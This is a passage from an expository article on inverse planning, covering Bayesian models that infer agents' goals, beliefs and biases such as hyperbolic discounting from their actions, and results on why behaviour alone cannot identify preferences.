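# Inverse planning models for inferring the goals of biased agents

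## Inferring a goal by inverting a model of planning

Inverse planning is a method from cognitive science for inferring an agent's goals from its actions. The observer starts with a model of how agents plan, calculates how probable the observed actions would be under each candidate goal, and then uses Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each goal is given those actions. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum developed the method at MIT to explain how people infer goals from movement. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman later extended it to agents with false beliefs and inconsistent preferences.

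Inverse planning needs a model of planning because an action alone reveals little about the agent's goal. Suppose a woman walks past a bakery without going in. If she chooses well and knows the bakery is open, she probably doesn't want bread. But if she is lost in thought, or thinks the bakery is shut, she may want bread badly. Inferring her goal therefore requires an assumption about how she chooses, and inverse planning makes that assumption explicit enough to compute with. Agents who depart from the assumption in a consistent direction are a problem because the error carries over into the inferred goal.

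### The forward model and its inverse

A *utility function* assigns each outcome a number for how much the agent values it (machine-learning papers usually call it a reward function). A *planner* is the procedure, good or bad, that turns the agent's utilities and beliefs into a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Inverse planning works backwards from a few observed actions to infer the agent's utilities.

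Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision problem (MDP). An MDP lists the possible states of the world, the actions open to the agent in each state, the probability that a given action leads to a given next state, and the utility or cost of each action. In their mazes, the state is the agent's position and the layout of walls and goals. The agent can stay put or step north, south, east or west at a cost of 1, or step diagonally at a cost of √2. The costs stop once the agent reaches its goal, so a perfect planner takes the shortest path.

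Real agents sometimes take a worse step, and the model allows for this with softmax choice:

P(action | state, goal) ∝ exp(β × expected utility of the action)

The expected utility here includes the utility lost over the rest of the journey. The parameter β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and when β is large it almost always picks the best action. Its errors are random, but those that lose more utility are less likely.

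Multiplying the softmax probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path under a goal. Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, meaning how probable the observer took each goal to be before seeing anything.

An example with two possible goals, A and B, with equal priors, shows the effect of β. Each step towards A costs 1 less than the alternative if the goal is A, and 1 more if the goal is B. At β = 2, an agent that wants A steps towards A with probability 0.88, and an agent that wants B does so by mistake with probability 0.12. A single step towards A therefore raises the probability of A from 0.5 to 0.88, and a second step raises it to 0.98. At β = 0.5, the same two steps raise it to only 0.62 and 0.73. Each step multiplies the odds on A by e^β, so an observer who sets β too high will infer a strong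 preference from an arbitrary step.

The observer can also use the planning model to predict the agent's next action. The observer works out what the agent would do next under each goal, then averages those predictions, weighting each one by the probability of its goal given the agent's past actions.

### Older versions of the idea

The philosopher Daniel Dennett described the informal version in 1987 as the "intentional stance", in which we predict an agent by assuming that it will do what best achieves its desires, given its beliefs. Gergely, Nadasdy and colleagues (1995) reported in *Taking the intentional stance at 12 months of age* that one-year-olds interpret movement in a similar way. *Bayesian models of human action understanding* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe) describes the key comparison, in which infants watched a coloured circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When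 the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer if the circle still took the curved path than if it went straight. Infants who had first seen the same curved path with no obstacle in the way looked equally long at both.

Csibra and Gergely, in *Teleological understanding of actions*, argue that an infant can infer a goal without attributing any mental states. The infant only has to check whether the movement is the most efficient means to some end in the world as it is. The 2009 models formalise this simpler version. They assume that the agent sees the whole maze, so its beliefs are always true.

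Engineers came to the problem separately. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) set out to infer a utility function from observed, optimal behaviour, and found that many utility functions fit the same policy. Baker et al. relax the assumption of optimal behaviour to softmax choice and consider only the sorts of goal that people naturally attribute to each other.

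### Four ways to explain a detour

The 2009 paper opens with a woman who is walking down the street, stops, turns and runs the other way. She might be acting erratically. She might have changed her mind, or she might have just posted a letter and be rushing to her next errand. Baker and colleagues built a model for each reading, plus a shortcut for comparison:

- **M1** gives the agent one fixed goal, which it pursues until it gets there.
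- **M2** lets the goal change along the way. A parameter γ sets the probability of a change after each action.
- **M3** keeps the final goal fixed but allows a subgoal on the way to it, with prior probability κ.
- **H**, the heuristic, looks only at the last movement and guesses whatever the agent just moved towards. Formally it is M2 with γ at its maximum of 1, so that the past carries no information about the present goal.

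M1 can explain a detour only as noise. This requires a lower β, which also makes every other step weaker evidence of the goal. M2 can keep β high by explaining the detour as a change of goal, while M3 can explain it as an intermediate stop on the way to the goal.

The two-goal example shows how much the models' answers can differ. If the agent takes two steps towards A and then one towards B, at β = 2, M1 adds up the evidence from all three steps and gives A a probability of 0.88, while H uses only the last step and gives A 0.12. For M2, one can use the updating rule in *Goal Inference as Inverse Planning* (Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe, 2007), an earlier version of the work with the labels M2 and M3 swapped. Before weighing each new step, the observer moves some probability from each goal to the other, in case the agent has switched. With a one-in-four chance of switching, A ends up at 0.26,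 because the early steps still count but the last one outweighs them.

None of the four models can represent systematic bias, a departure from good choice that runs in a predictable direction. Suppose a man sets out for the gym, sincerely intending to get there, but turns into the same café every time. Hyperbolic discounting, which makes preferences reverse as a temptation comes near, would produce this pattern. Under M1, each visit is a separate accident. Under M2, he changes his goal at the café door, and under M3, he planned to stop for coffee all along. No setting of β, γ or κ represents a man who wanted to go to the gym and predictably failed. M3 is arguably the most misleading here, because the more regularly he lapses, the stronger the evidence appears that he planned the stop.

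### Three experiments in a maze

Baker and colleagues tested the models against the judgements of people recruited at MIT. Participants watched a dot move through a simple maze and were told that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal.

In the first experiment, 16 participants saw part of an alien's path through a maze and rated how likely each of three marked goals was at that moment. The experiment used 99 different animations, and the wall in the alien's way was solid in some mazes and had a gap the alien could pass through in others. In the second experiment, another 16 people saw the whole path and then rated which goal the alien had had in mind at some earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four trips by the same alien to the same goal, then judged whether, from a new starting place, it would take the direct route or one through a possible subgoal.

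The correlations between each model's output and the average human rating are cross-validated, so that a model doesn't gain an unfair advantage from having extra parameters.

| Task | Participants | M1 | M2 | M3 | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal right now | 16 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Goal at an earlier point | 16 | 0.57 | 0.95 | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Next route | 23 | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.54 |

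In the first row, H nearly matches M2 because on most paths the alien heads straight for a possible goal, so its last movement is as good a clue as the whole history. The difference is small but statistically significant (p = 0.032), and it comes from judgments at the tenth and eleventh steps in mazes with a gap in the wall. By the tenth step the alien has passed the wall, and its latest movements fit A and B equally well. But earlier it went around the wall even though the gap offered a shorter way to B. Participants took this into account and rated A nearly twice as likely as B. H doesn't use earlier movements, so its ratings for the two were about equal.

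The eleventh step also separates M2 from M1. If the alien now turned clearly towards B, people switched to B at once, as did M2 and H. M3 switched only weakly, and M1 still favored A because of all the earlier evidence. These trials account for all of H's outliers and most of those of M1 and M3.

M1 and M3 do badly on the second task because each assigns one final goal to the whole path. The inferred goal is therefore the same at every point along the path, while people's answers changed from point to point.

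The third task reverses the ranking. M1 always predicts the direct route. M2 and H, which Baker and colleagues had to extend to make predictions for this task, treat a past detour as an arbitrary change of goal and therefore predict more arbitrary changes. Only M3 can use a past detour to predict that the agent will go via the same spot from a new starting point. So no single model performs best on every task, and the kind of goal people attribute seems to depend on the task.

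### Why the observer does not invent an errand for every bend

With enough subgoals, M3 could fit any path perfectly, since every wobble could be a place the agent meant to visit. Bayes' rule limits this overfitting without any special penalty, an effect statisticians call the Bayesian Occam's razor. There are many more complex goals than simple ones, so each complex goal gets only a small share of the prior probability. A complex goal is therefore favored over a simple one only if it makes the observed path much more probable.

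The maze in the third experiment was 17 squares by 8, so a subgoal could be in up to 136 places. Suppose half the prior goes to the plain trip and the other half is spread evenly over trips with one subgoal. Any particular subgoal is then initially 136 times less probable than no subgoal. At β = 2, a detour that wastes two units of cost raises the subgoal's odds by a factor of roughly e⁴, or 55, so the plain trip remains the better explanation. A detour that wastes three units raises them by a factor of about 400, which makes the subgoal the better explanation. Two separate trips through the same square that each waste two units would also be enough, because together they raise the odds by a factor of about 3,000.

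People's ratings in the third experiment followed this pattern. They inferred a subgoal more strongly when the detour was longer and when several trips from different starting points passed through the same spot. They did not infer one when the alien had only gone around a wall. An earlier experiment in *Bayesian models of human action understanding* isolates the effect. Sixteen observers watched a mouse run to a piece of cheese four times, always through the same unmarked spot. In one condition the spot lay roughly on the direct route, and in the other the mouse made a detour to reach it. At first, all the observers expected the mouse to take the direct route next time. Only those who saw the repeated detours came to expect another, and they grew more confident with each run.

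The razor helps prevent us from reading meaning into small, random deviations, but it doesn't help with the man and his café, because his detours are long and repeated and always go through the same place.

### Agreement with people is not accuracy about goals

All these correlations measure agreement with human judgement. A correlation of 0.97 means that M2's probabilities roughly matched the average participant's. It doesn't show how often, if ever, M2 found the right goal. The aliens were dots moving along paths that the experimenters had drawn, each with a chosen destination, but the correlations are calculated without using those destinations. If people share a mistake about how agents choose, a model that makes the same mistake will score higher than one that corrects it.

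The 2009 paper also computes how probable each model makes the drawn paths themselves, without using people's ratings. M2 does best on the paths of the first two experiments and M3 on those of the third, just as they did in predicting the ratings. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that participants sensibly adopted whichever kind of goal best explained what they were seeing. But H, which came within 0.01 of M2 in predicting people's ratings in the first experiment, makes that experiment's paths less probable than any other model does. A model can therefore predict an observer's judgments well without explaining the agent's behavior well. And because the paths were drawn, how well a model explains them doesn't show how real people walk.

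Baker and his co-authors think people may plan and interpret simple movement near-optimally, since humans evolved to handle such tasks. They also allow that our picture of other minds, like our intuitive physics, may be simpler than what it describes. Their experiments can't distinguish between these two possibilities.

### Adding beliefs: the food trucks

The maze models assume that the agent sees everything, but Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) dropped that assumption in *Bayesian Theory of Mind*. Their agent is a hungry student on a campus with two parking spots, where he might find a Korean, Lebanese or Mexican food truck. He can see the Korean truck in one spot but can't see the other spot, which is behind a building. He walks past the Korean truck, looks round the corner, finds the Lebanese truck and goes back to the Korean one. Most people conclude that he was hoping for the Mexican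 truck, even though it never appears in the scene.

To reproduce this the model needs a partially observable MDP, in which the agent sees only part of the state and holds a probability for each way the rest might be. The student starts with some belief about the hidden spot, updates it by Bayes' rule when the spot comes into view, and plans by softmax choice, trading the utility of each truck against the cost of walking. The observer then infers beliefs and utilities together. For a single action, the version in Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, multiplies four terms:

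P(beliefs, desires, percept, situation | action) ∝ P(action | updated belief, desires) × P(updated belief | percept, initial belief) × P(percept | situation) × P(initial belief, desires, situation)

In the 2011 study, 16 participants rated how much the student liked each truck and what he had first expected to find behind the building. The model's correlation with their ratings was 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.11 for a version in which the student always knows where the trucks are, and 0.61 and 0.39 for one in which he has beliefs but never updates them. Leaving out beliefs, or their updating, therefore made the model's inferences about desires, as well as beliefs, match the participants' ratings less closely.

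The first experiment in the 2017 paper has the same 78 scenarios and the same number of recruits and exclusions, so it looks like a fuller analysis of the same data more than a replication. Its second experiment was new. There 176 people recruited online knew the agent's order of preference among three food carts, but not where the carts were, and had to work out the locations from the agent's search. The cross-validated correlations were:

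| Model | Desires | Beliefs | Cart locations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.91 |
| Agent knows the true state | 0.72 | −0.02 | 0.63 |
| Walking costs nothing | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
| Motion cues only | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.61 |

The motion-cue model is competitive on beliefs, but Baker and colleagues had to fit ten weights to the data, and its predictions mostly fall into two clusters. The full model's 0.91 for desires is weaker evidence than 73 independent successes would be, because the scenarios come in only seven basic types. Once the analysis controls for type, the model does not detectably predict the remaining differences in people's desire ratings.

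Baker and colleagues set aside five scenarios, leaving 73. In those five, the student walks around the left side of a building when the right side would have been shorter, whatever he wanted or believed. They are the only scenarios with no rational explanation, and in the 2011 analysis they account for most of the largest gaps between the model and the participants. The 2017 paper suggests that people may overextend the assumption of rationality to settings where others do not plan well. In that case, the model would correctly describe how observers infer goals, but not how the people they observe plan.

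## Modelling false beliefs and inconsistent choices

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) argue in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* that an observer who treats systematic bias as random noise will get people's preferences wrong. They use the example of someone who smokes every day but wants to quit and regrets each cigarette. Because this person keeps smoking, the observer may conclude that they prefer to smoke. The mistake is easy to miss because this conclusion predicts very well whether the person will smoke tomorrow.

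Given two options, a softmax agent picks the one with lower utility at most half the time, even when β is close to zero. If smoking were an independent choice each day, a softmax agent who gets more utility from abstaining would smoke for thirty days in a row with a probability of at most one in a billion. An observer who allows only for softmax noise will therefore infer that someone who smokes every day gets more utility from smoking, even if that person actually gets more from abstaining.

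The online textbook *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs*, by Evans and Stuhlmüller with John Salvatier and Daniel Filan, considers whether false beliefs could explain a smoker's choices. Its smoker, Fred, knows the health risks and has learned from earlier attempts to quit what the cravings are like. For Fred to briefly believe that smoking is worth it whenever a craving comes, he would have to observe something that changed his belief. A craving changes what he wants but gives him no information about the world.

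Evans and his co-authors therefore change the planner itself. Their agents can start with false beliefs, as in the food-truck study, and can discount the future hyperbolically.

### Why hyperbolic discounting reverses preferences

A hyperbolic discounter multiplies the utility of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1+kd), where a larger k means steeper discounting. With k = 1 and delays in days, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth only 55, so the agent takes the $100. But $110 in 31 days is worth 3.44 and $100 in 30 days is worth 3.23, so the agent prefers the larger sum. On day 30, the agent changes its mind and takes the $100.

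The reversal happens because a one-day delay halves an outcome's value if the delay starts now, but reduces it by only about 3% if the delay starts in a month. Under exponential discounting, each day of delay reduces value by the same proportion, so an agent's preference between two dated payments stays the same as the dates approach. In slides on the paper, Evans and colleagues note that any other form of discounting makes an agent inconsistent over time.

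How the agent plans depends on both its discount curve and how it expects to rank its options later. A *Naive* agent assumes it will keep ranking them as it does today, while a *Sophisticated* agent correctly predicts that its ranking will change. The economists O'Donoghue and Rabin discussed this distinction in 1999, and Evans and colleagues later built it into a model of step-by-step planning.

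### A walk past the donut shop

The numbers in this example don't come from the paper. An agent with k = 1 is looking for lunch, and walking doesn't reduce its utility. As in the paper, each restaurant's utility has an immediate and a delayed part, to represent temptation. A donut gives +10 on arrival and −7 one step later, for a total of 3. A vegetarian café gives +4 on arrival and +6 one step later, for a total of 10. The donut shop is three steps up the street, and the café is two steps beyond it.

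| Steps to the donut shop | Discounted value of donut | Discounted value of café |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.10 | 1.52 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 1.80 |
| 1 | 2.67 | 2.20 |
| 0 | 6.50 | 2.83 |

At the start the café is worth more, so the Naive agent heads for it and expects to walk past the donut shop. By the time the agent is one step from the shop, its preference has reversed, and at the door the donut is worth more than twice as much as the café. The agent stops there and gets a total of 3 when it could have had 10.

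The Sophisticated agent foresees that the direct route would end in a donut, which is worth 1.10 from where it stands. It takes a detour that avoids the shop, because reaching the café that way, in six steps, is worth 1.32. If there were no detour, it would knowingly go and get the donut, and an observer who saw only that walk would have little reason to think it wanted the café.

### The planner in full

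Evans and colleagues write the value of taking action a in state s, at delay d from now, as

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + E[EU(s′, a′, d + 1)]

The first term is the discounted utility of the action itself. The second is the average value of everything that follows, where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the agent expects to take there. The agent then chooses by softmax over these values. The two types of agent differ only in how they predict a′:

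- A Naive agent predicts the choice it would make at delay d + 1. It imagines its later self looking at the donut from the same distance as it does now.
- A Sophisticated agent predicts the choice it would make at delay 0. It imagines its later self standing at the door, with the donut available immediately.

When either agent really acts, the delay is 0, so only the Sophisticated agent's prediction is correct. The Sophisticated agent still discounts the results of that later choice from today's standpoint, so it avoids the shop. It knows that it will want the donut at the door, but it currently prefers not to eat it. If k = 0, neither agent mispredicts its later choices, and both become the ordinary softmax planner.

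The model represents a false belief as a misleading starting belief p(s) about the state of the world. The agent then updates correctly on evidence by Bayes' rule, as the hungry student did in the food-truck study, so someone who thinks a restaurant is open will stop thinking so on seeing the closed door. Modelling people who ignore or forget what they have seen requires a different approach, such as the model with decaying memory that Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2026) propose in *More than Irrational*.

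### Inferring everything at once

The observer doesn't know in advance whether the agent is biased. An agent is defined by five unknowns: its utilities U, its starting beliefs p(s), its type Y (no discounting, Naive or Sophisticated), its discount strength k and its β. Bayes' rule applies to all five together:

P(U, p(s), Y, k, β | actions) ∝ P(actions | U, p(s), Y, k, β) × P(U, p(s), Y, k, β)

The first factor on the right is the probability of the agent's whole path, as in the maze models. The second is the prior, in which Evans and colleagues give each unknown an independent uniform distribution over a bounded range. They wrote the planner as a short program in WebPPL, a language for probabilistic models, and divided the continuous quantities into a grid so that the computer could check every combination.

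The result is a *joint* posterior, which records how the unknowns depend on one another. This matters because a walk often reveals how two quantities are related without revealing the value of either. Evans developed models of the same two kinds in a 2015 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences*, and points out that inference gets harder even when an agent's beliefs only *might* be inaccurate, because the observer has to consider more explanations.

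### Alice, Beth and the closed noodle shop

The paper's examples take place on a small grid of streets with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain, D1 and D2. Alice starts along the shortest route to the café, then turns off and eats at D2. Because D1 is closer to her starting point, her path is a mistake whether she prefers donuts or the café. If she had wanted a donut all along, she should have gone to D1, and if she wanted the café, she should have kept walking.

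When the observer knows that Alice's beliefs are accurate and that the two branches are identical, Evans and colleagues' model implies that either her choices are very noisy or she is Naive. If she is Naive, the café must have more utility for her than the donut shop, since she set out for it, but not so much more that she could have resisted the donut shop. In the illustrative example, a Naive agent sets out for the café and then gives in if the café's delayed payoff is between about 3 and 21. One walk therefore shows which place Alice prefers but only loosely limits how strong that preference could be.

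Beth reaches the café by a longer route that avoids D2 and goes past the noodle shop. If she is Sophisticated, she must value the café enough not to go straight to a donut shop, but not so much that she could walk past D2 without giving in. These limits depend on her discount strength, k. With the illustrative numbers and k = 1, the detour makes sense when the café's delayed payoff is between about 4 and 21. With k = 2, the range is about 5 to 48, so an observer who doesn't know k is even less certain how much Beth values the café.

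More observations would narrow such ranges, though not necessarily to a single answer. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) shows that the behaviour of such agents generally doesn't reveal enough about their utilities to identify the correct optimal policy.

Now suppose that the noodle shop is closed and Beth may not know it. She may have taken the detour to get noodles, found the shop closed and carried on to the café. In the joint posterior, a strong belief that the shop is open goes with a high utility for noodles, because otherwise she would have had no reason to walk that way. If she didn't believe it was open, her utility for noodles makes no difference to the probability of her path, so the path is no evidence of whether she likes them. The same detour can therefore be evidence of self-control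 or of ignorance, and what it implies about her tastes depends on which explanation is correct.

### Two donuts and one salad

In the last example, the observer sees one agent in three street layouts. The agent eats at a donut shop twice and reaches the café once, by Beth's detour. The model gives a probability of 0.59 (±0.05) that the agent prefers the café, whereas counting choices would favour donuts. A Sophisticated agent that can't avoid a donut shop may settle for a donut, but the detour is hard to explain unless the agent values the café.

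That is only about 1.4 to 1 in favour, though Evans and colleagues report that the figure rises as they lower the prior probability of high noise. A model without time inconsistency infers a preference for donuts and treats the detour as noise, so its predictions of future choices are very uncertain.

In this model, the agent "prefers" whichever restaurant gives more total utility before discounting. One could object that the agent also has a real preference when it is at the donut shop's door, and that this definition gives priority to the preference behind the original plan over the one that led the agent to abandon it. The agent's lunch choices can't settle that disagreement, because it is about what "prefers" should mean.

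### What an observer loses by leaving the bias out

The textbook has a clearer case of a wrong prediction. An agent has ten days to finish a task that takes 1 unit of effort and brings a reward afterwards. It waits until the last possible moment to do it. One observer assumes softmax choice without discounting, while a second also allows for Naive discounting.

A Naive agent would behave this way because working tomorrow looks better than working today. Suppose, again for illustration, that k = 1, the reward is 2.5 and arrives one day after the work, and there is no penalty for waiting. Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25, and working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33. The comparison is the same every day, so the agent delays until the last possible day, when it works because 0.25 is better than nothing.

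With two days to go, the first observer is almost certain that the agent doesn't care enough to do the task, and gives a probability of 0.005 that it will do it at the last minute. The second gives about 0.2, allowing for the possibility that the agent is unbiased and doesn't care, or discounts so steeply that it won't work even then. When the agent does the task, the first observer suddenly has to conclude that it values the reward highly and chooses extremely erratically, having missed a good option nine times out of ten. The second raises its estimate of the reward and barely changes its estimate of the noise.

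### Do people explain the walks in the same way?

Evans and colleagues ran three experiments to see whether people draw similar conclusions from the restaurant maps.

In the first, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. They knew that the agent had accurate knowledge, and they had already seen it go to the café twice. They then scored four explanations from 1 to 3. The highest average scores went to giving in to temptation for Alice and avoiding temptation for Beth. The other explanations Evans and colleagues offered included a liking for variety, a preference for donuts and, in Beth's case, a preference for a long walk. The result shows that people find temptation plausible once they have good reason to rule out ignorance and a simple taste for donuts, but not that they would think of it first. The four explanations did, however, come from the most common answers in a pilot study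 where people wrote their own.

The second experiment removed those supports. There were no earlier visits to the café, the agent might have false beliefs, the two donut branches might differ in quality, and the noodle shop on Beth's route was closed. Thirty-one people explained Alice's walk in writing and 40 explained Beth's, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and other. Some participants described temptation unprompted ("The temptation was too much to fight", wrote one), but false belief and preference were both more common. People suggested, for example, that the agent hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, or that the agent liked the second one more.

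The model also ranked temptation below the other two. Even a Naive agent takes Alice's path only if its utilities fall in a narrow range, so the hypothesis that she is Naive assigns most of its probability to walks she didn't take. The same Occam effect kept the maze model from inferring unnecessary subgoals. Evans and colleagues report that people and the model agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations, but this is a weak test because there were only four categories, one of them "other". It is more informative that, without other information about the agent, both rated bias a less likely explanation than ignorance or taste.

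In the third experiment, 50 people saw the three lunches and judged whether the agent preferred the café or the donut shop. The café got 54%, which Evans and colleagues describe as a majority in line with the model's 0.59. Their 95% interval of ±7 percentage points includes an even split, and it may be too narrow. If each person gave one answer, the split was 27 to 23, and the usual formula gives a standard error of about 7 points and a 95% interval of about ±14 points.

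The comparison with 0.59 is rough in any case, because 0.59 is how confident a single observer should be, while the experiment measured the share of people who gave an answer. If all 50 participants had been 59% confident in the café and had named the likelier option, the café would have got 100%. The experiment does count against the idea that people simply take the most frequent choice to be the preferred one, since nearly everyone would then have said donuts. We can't tell from the vote whether the participants who didn't say donuts reasoned about temptation or just guessed.

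### The limits the researchers acknowledge

Evans and colleagues call the work a first step. Their stated priorities are more realistic domains and an alternative to human judgement as the standard for testing an algorithm. Kumar (2016) explains the choice of standard in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project page from the Future of Life Institute, which funded the research. Algorithms for learning preferences were still primitive, so the researchers assumed that people provide a "gold standard", at least for simple everyday situations.

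The project summary on that page had proposed a stronger test, which was to run the algorithms on real-world data and compare their inferences with people's own judgements about what they prefer. The 2016 experiments instead asked outside observers about invented characters such as Alice, so the inferences could not be compared with the choosers' own accounts of what they wanted.

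## Can behaviour alone separate preferences from biases?

All the models so far infer what an agent wants by assuming something about how it plans. An observer might hope to drop the assumption and simply watch for long enough, until the agent's behaviour reveals both its preferences and its biases. A short argument suggests that this can't work:

1. An agent's behaviour is the product of its utility function and its planner.
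2. The observer sees only the product.
3. Many different pairs of planner and utility function give the same product.
4. So behaviour alone doesn't tell the observer which utility function the agent has.

Suppose a man stands between a donut shop and a café, and goes into the donut shop. At least three pairs predict this:

| Planner | Utility of donut | Utility of café |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the option with the most utility | 1 | 0 |
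| Picks the option with the least utility | −1 | 0 |
| Goes to the donut shop whatever the utilities | anything | anything |

All three pairs predict every visit, so a year of daily visits wouldn't help the observer choose between them. If the man goes to the café on Sundays, the observer can adjust each pair to match. Perhaps he likes the café on Sundays, or he dislikes it then and picks what he dislikes, or his fixed routine has a Sunday exception. Preferences are *identifiable* from a given kind of data if an unlimited amount of it would single out the true ones, and the man's preferences aren't identifiable from his behaviour.

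Separating preferences from biases is a harder problem than the one Ng and Russell found, in which many utility functions fit the same optimal policy. An observer who knows that the agent is optimal can remove that ambiguity, apart from a harmless choice of units, by watching the agent in enough different environments, but new environments may not help if the agent's planner is unknown.

### What simplicity can and can't do

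Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state the argument as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer knows the agent's complete policy and everything about the environment, so further observation would add nothing. They then prove that for any policy and any utility function, some planner maps that utility function to that policy. The proof takes one line, because a planner can ignore the utility function and output the policy directly.

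An assistant can't avoid this problem by acting cautiously. Armstrong and Mindermann use a result from Everitt and colleagues, who showed that whatever the assistant does, there is some utility function under which it loses at least half as much as it would by making the worst possible mistake. The person's behaviour doesn't rule out any utility function, so the assistant can't exclude this one.

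The obvious reply is that such planners are contrived and we should prefer simpler explanations. A preference for simplicity kept the maze models from inventing subgoals, but those models held the planner fixed. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether it still works when the planner is unknown too. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object, and consider three "degenerate" explanations that fit any policy:

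- The agent values nothing, and its planner just lists what it does.
- The agent gets utility 1 from whatever it does and 0 from anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest immediate utility.
- The agent gets utility −1 from whatever it does and 0 from anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest immediate utility.

No explanation that fits the policy can be much simpler than these three degenerate ones. In the simplest pair of planner and utilities that fits, running the planner on the utilities gives the policy, so a program for the policy needs only slightly more code than a program for the pair. Turning the policy into any of the degenerate explanations again adds only a little code.

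Armstrong and Mindermann also prove that any explanation of an agent's behaviour has an opposite of similar complexity. Flipping the signs of both the planner and the utilities turns an agent who pursues what they like into one who pursues what they hate. The policy stays the same, and the two minus signs add almost no code.

Both results require a "reasonable" programming language, meaning one in which these conversions add at most c bits, for some c that seems small. An unreasonable language could encode the true explanation as a single 0 and give every alternative an extremely long encoding.

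If each extra bit halves the prior probability, the guarantee with c = 10 still allows one explanation to start out about 1,000 times more probable than its mirror image. But there is no reason to expect this difference to favour the true explanation. A program that minimises a loss is about as short as one that maximises a reward, so which of the two is simpler depends on details of the programming language.

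Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but don't prove, that the true explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that a realistic account of a person must record how strong each bias is, including why an irrelevant number sways what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. If they are right, Occam's razor favours the degenerate explanations over the true one. Even if they are wrong and the true explanation is among the simplest, its mirror image is about as simple, so Occam's razor can't pick between the two.

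They conclude that the observer needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about the planner or the utilities that can't come from observation. For example, a smoker might say that he regrets each cigarette. Saying so is also behaviour, so the complete policy already includes it, and a planner that smokes and then complains fits that policy just as well as one that smokes by mistake. To treat the regret as evidence that smoking is a mistake, the observer has to assume that it is sincere and that it counts for more than the craving.

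Looking inside the agent might help. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a very strong hand and calls after her opponent has been betting confidently. She may want the money and have worked out the odds from the cards, or she may be in love with her opponent, want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will. An observer could examine her algorithm to see which calculation she made, but only if they knew what its variables stood for, and the variables in a human brain aren't labelled.

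### Accurate predictions, wrong preferences

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point informally in a 2015 essay, *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. In the "easy" version of the problem, the observer has unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations, and has to find only a reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers even this version wide open.

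Christiano's reason is that we normally judge a model by how well it predicts. A perfect model of the man who sets out for the gym predicts that he will turn into the café, and an assistant that copied the model would take him there. To do better, the assistant needs to know which parts of his behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore calls modelling those mistakes "the main affair", and we can't use predictive accuracy to check whether we have the right model of them. He accepts that simple error models are good enough for narrow tasks where people behave roughly rationally, such as driving from one place to another, but doubts that they would be enough for designing a city or running a company.

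An observer can infer the wrong preferences even when the data could in principle settle the question. In a 2017 post, Steinhardt and Evans discuss *misspecification*, which means using a model of the agent that leaves out how it really chooses. They imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly 99% of the time. A model that includes the goal could be right every time, but small errors elsewhere could easily bring its accuracy below 99%.

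Even a small error in the goal model can make the enjoyment model fit the behaviour better. Suppose the enjoyment model gives a probability of 0.99 to another day of the boring task, and therefore 0.01 to what happens on day 100. Suppose the goal model is right about the goal but expects too many days off, so it gives each day's actual behaviour a probability of 0.94. Over the 100 days, the enjoyment model makes the behaviour 1.8 times as probable as the goal model does. If the goal model's daily probability were 0.95 instead, it would fit better than the enjoyment model.

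The details of someone's behaviour may help reveal their goals, but Steinhardt and Evans think they are not a reliable guide. Someone studying for an exam reads differently from someone reading for fun, so a model that includes the exam should predict those details better. But in language modelling, they point out, simple models that ignored the tree structure of sentences predicted the next word better than models that included it. The data may also leave out the exam itself. Web logs, for example, might show only that a student read course notes most evenings.

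### Ruling out planners in advance

The 2016 model avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem because its prior admits only three kinds of planner. All three tend to choose what they expect to give more utility, which rules out the minimiser and the man with a fixed routine. This restriction is legitimate, but it makes the model's answer only as good as its list of planners. If Alice really stopped at the second donut shop because she saw a friend inside, the model would still have to attribute her stop to temptation, taste, false belief or noise.

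People may do something similar. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we constantly judge what others want and where they are irrational, and that our judgements often agree. The theorem also applies to human observers, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that don't come from observation. These shared assumptions could explain why participants in the restaurant experiments found temptation plausible.

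These assumptions could be false even if everyone shared them, and people share them only in part. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. They cite another in which people disagreed about which choices in a puzzle about gambles were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. The results of an algorithm that takes human judgement as its standard therefore depend on whom the researchers ask and when.

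### Choices that reveal more

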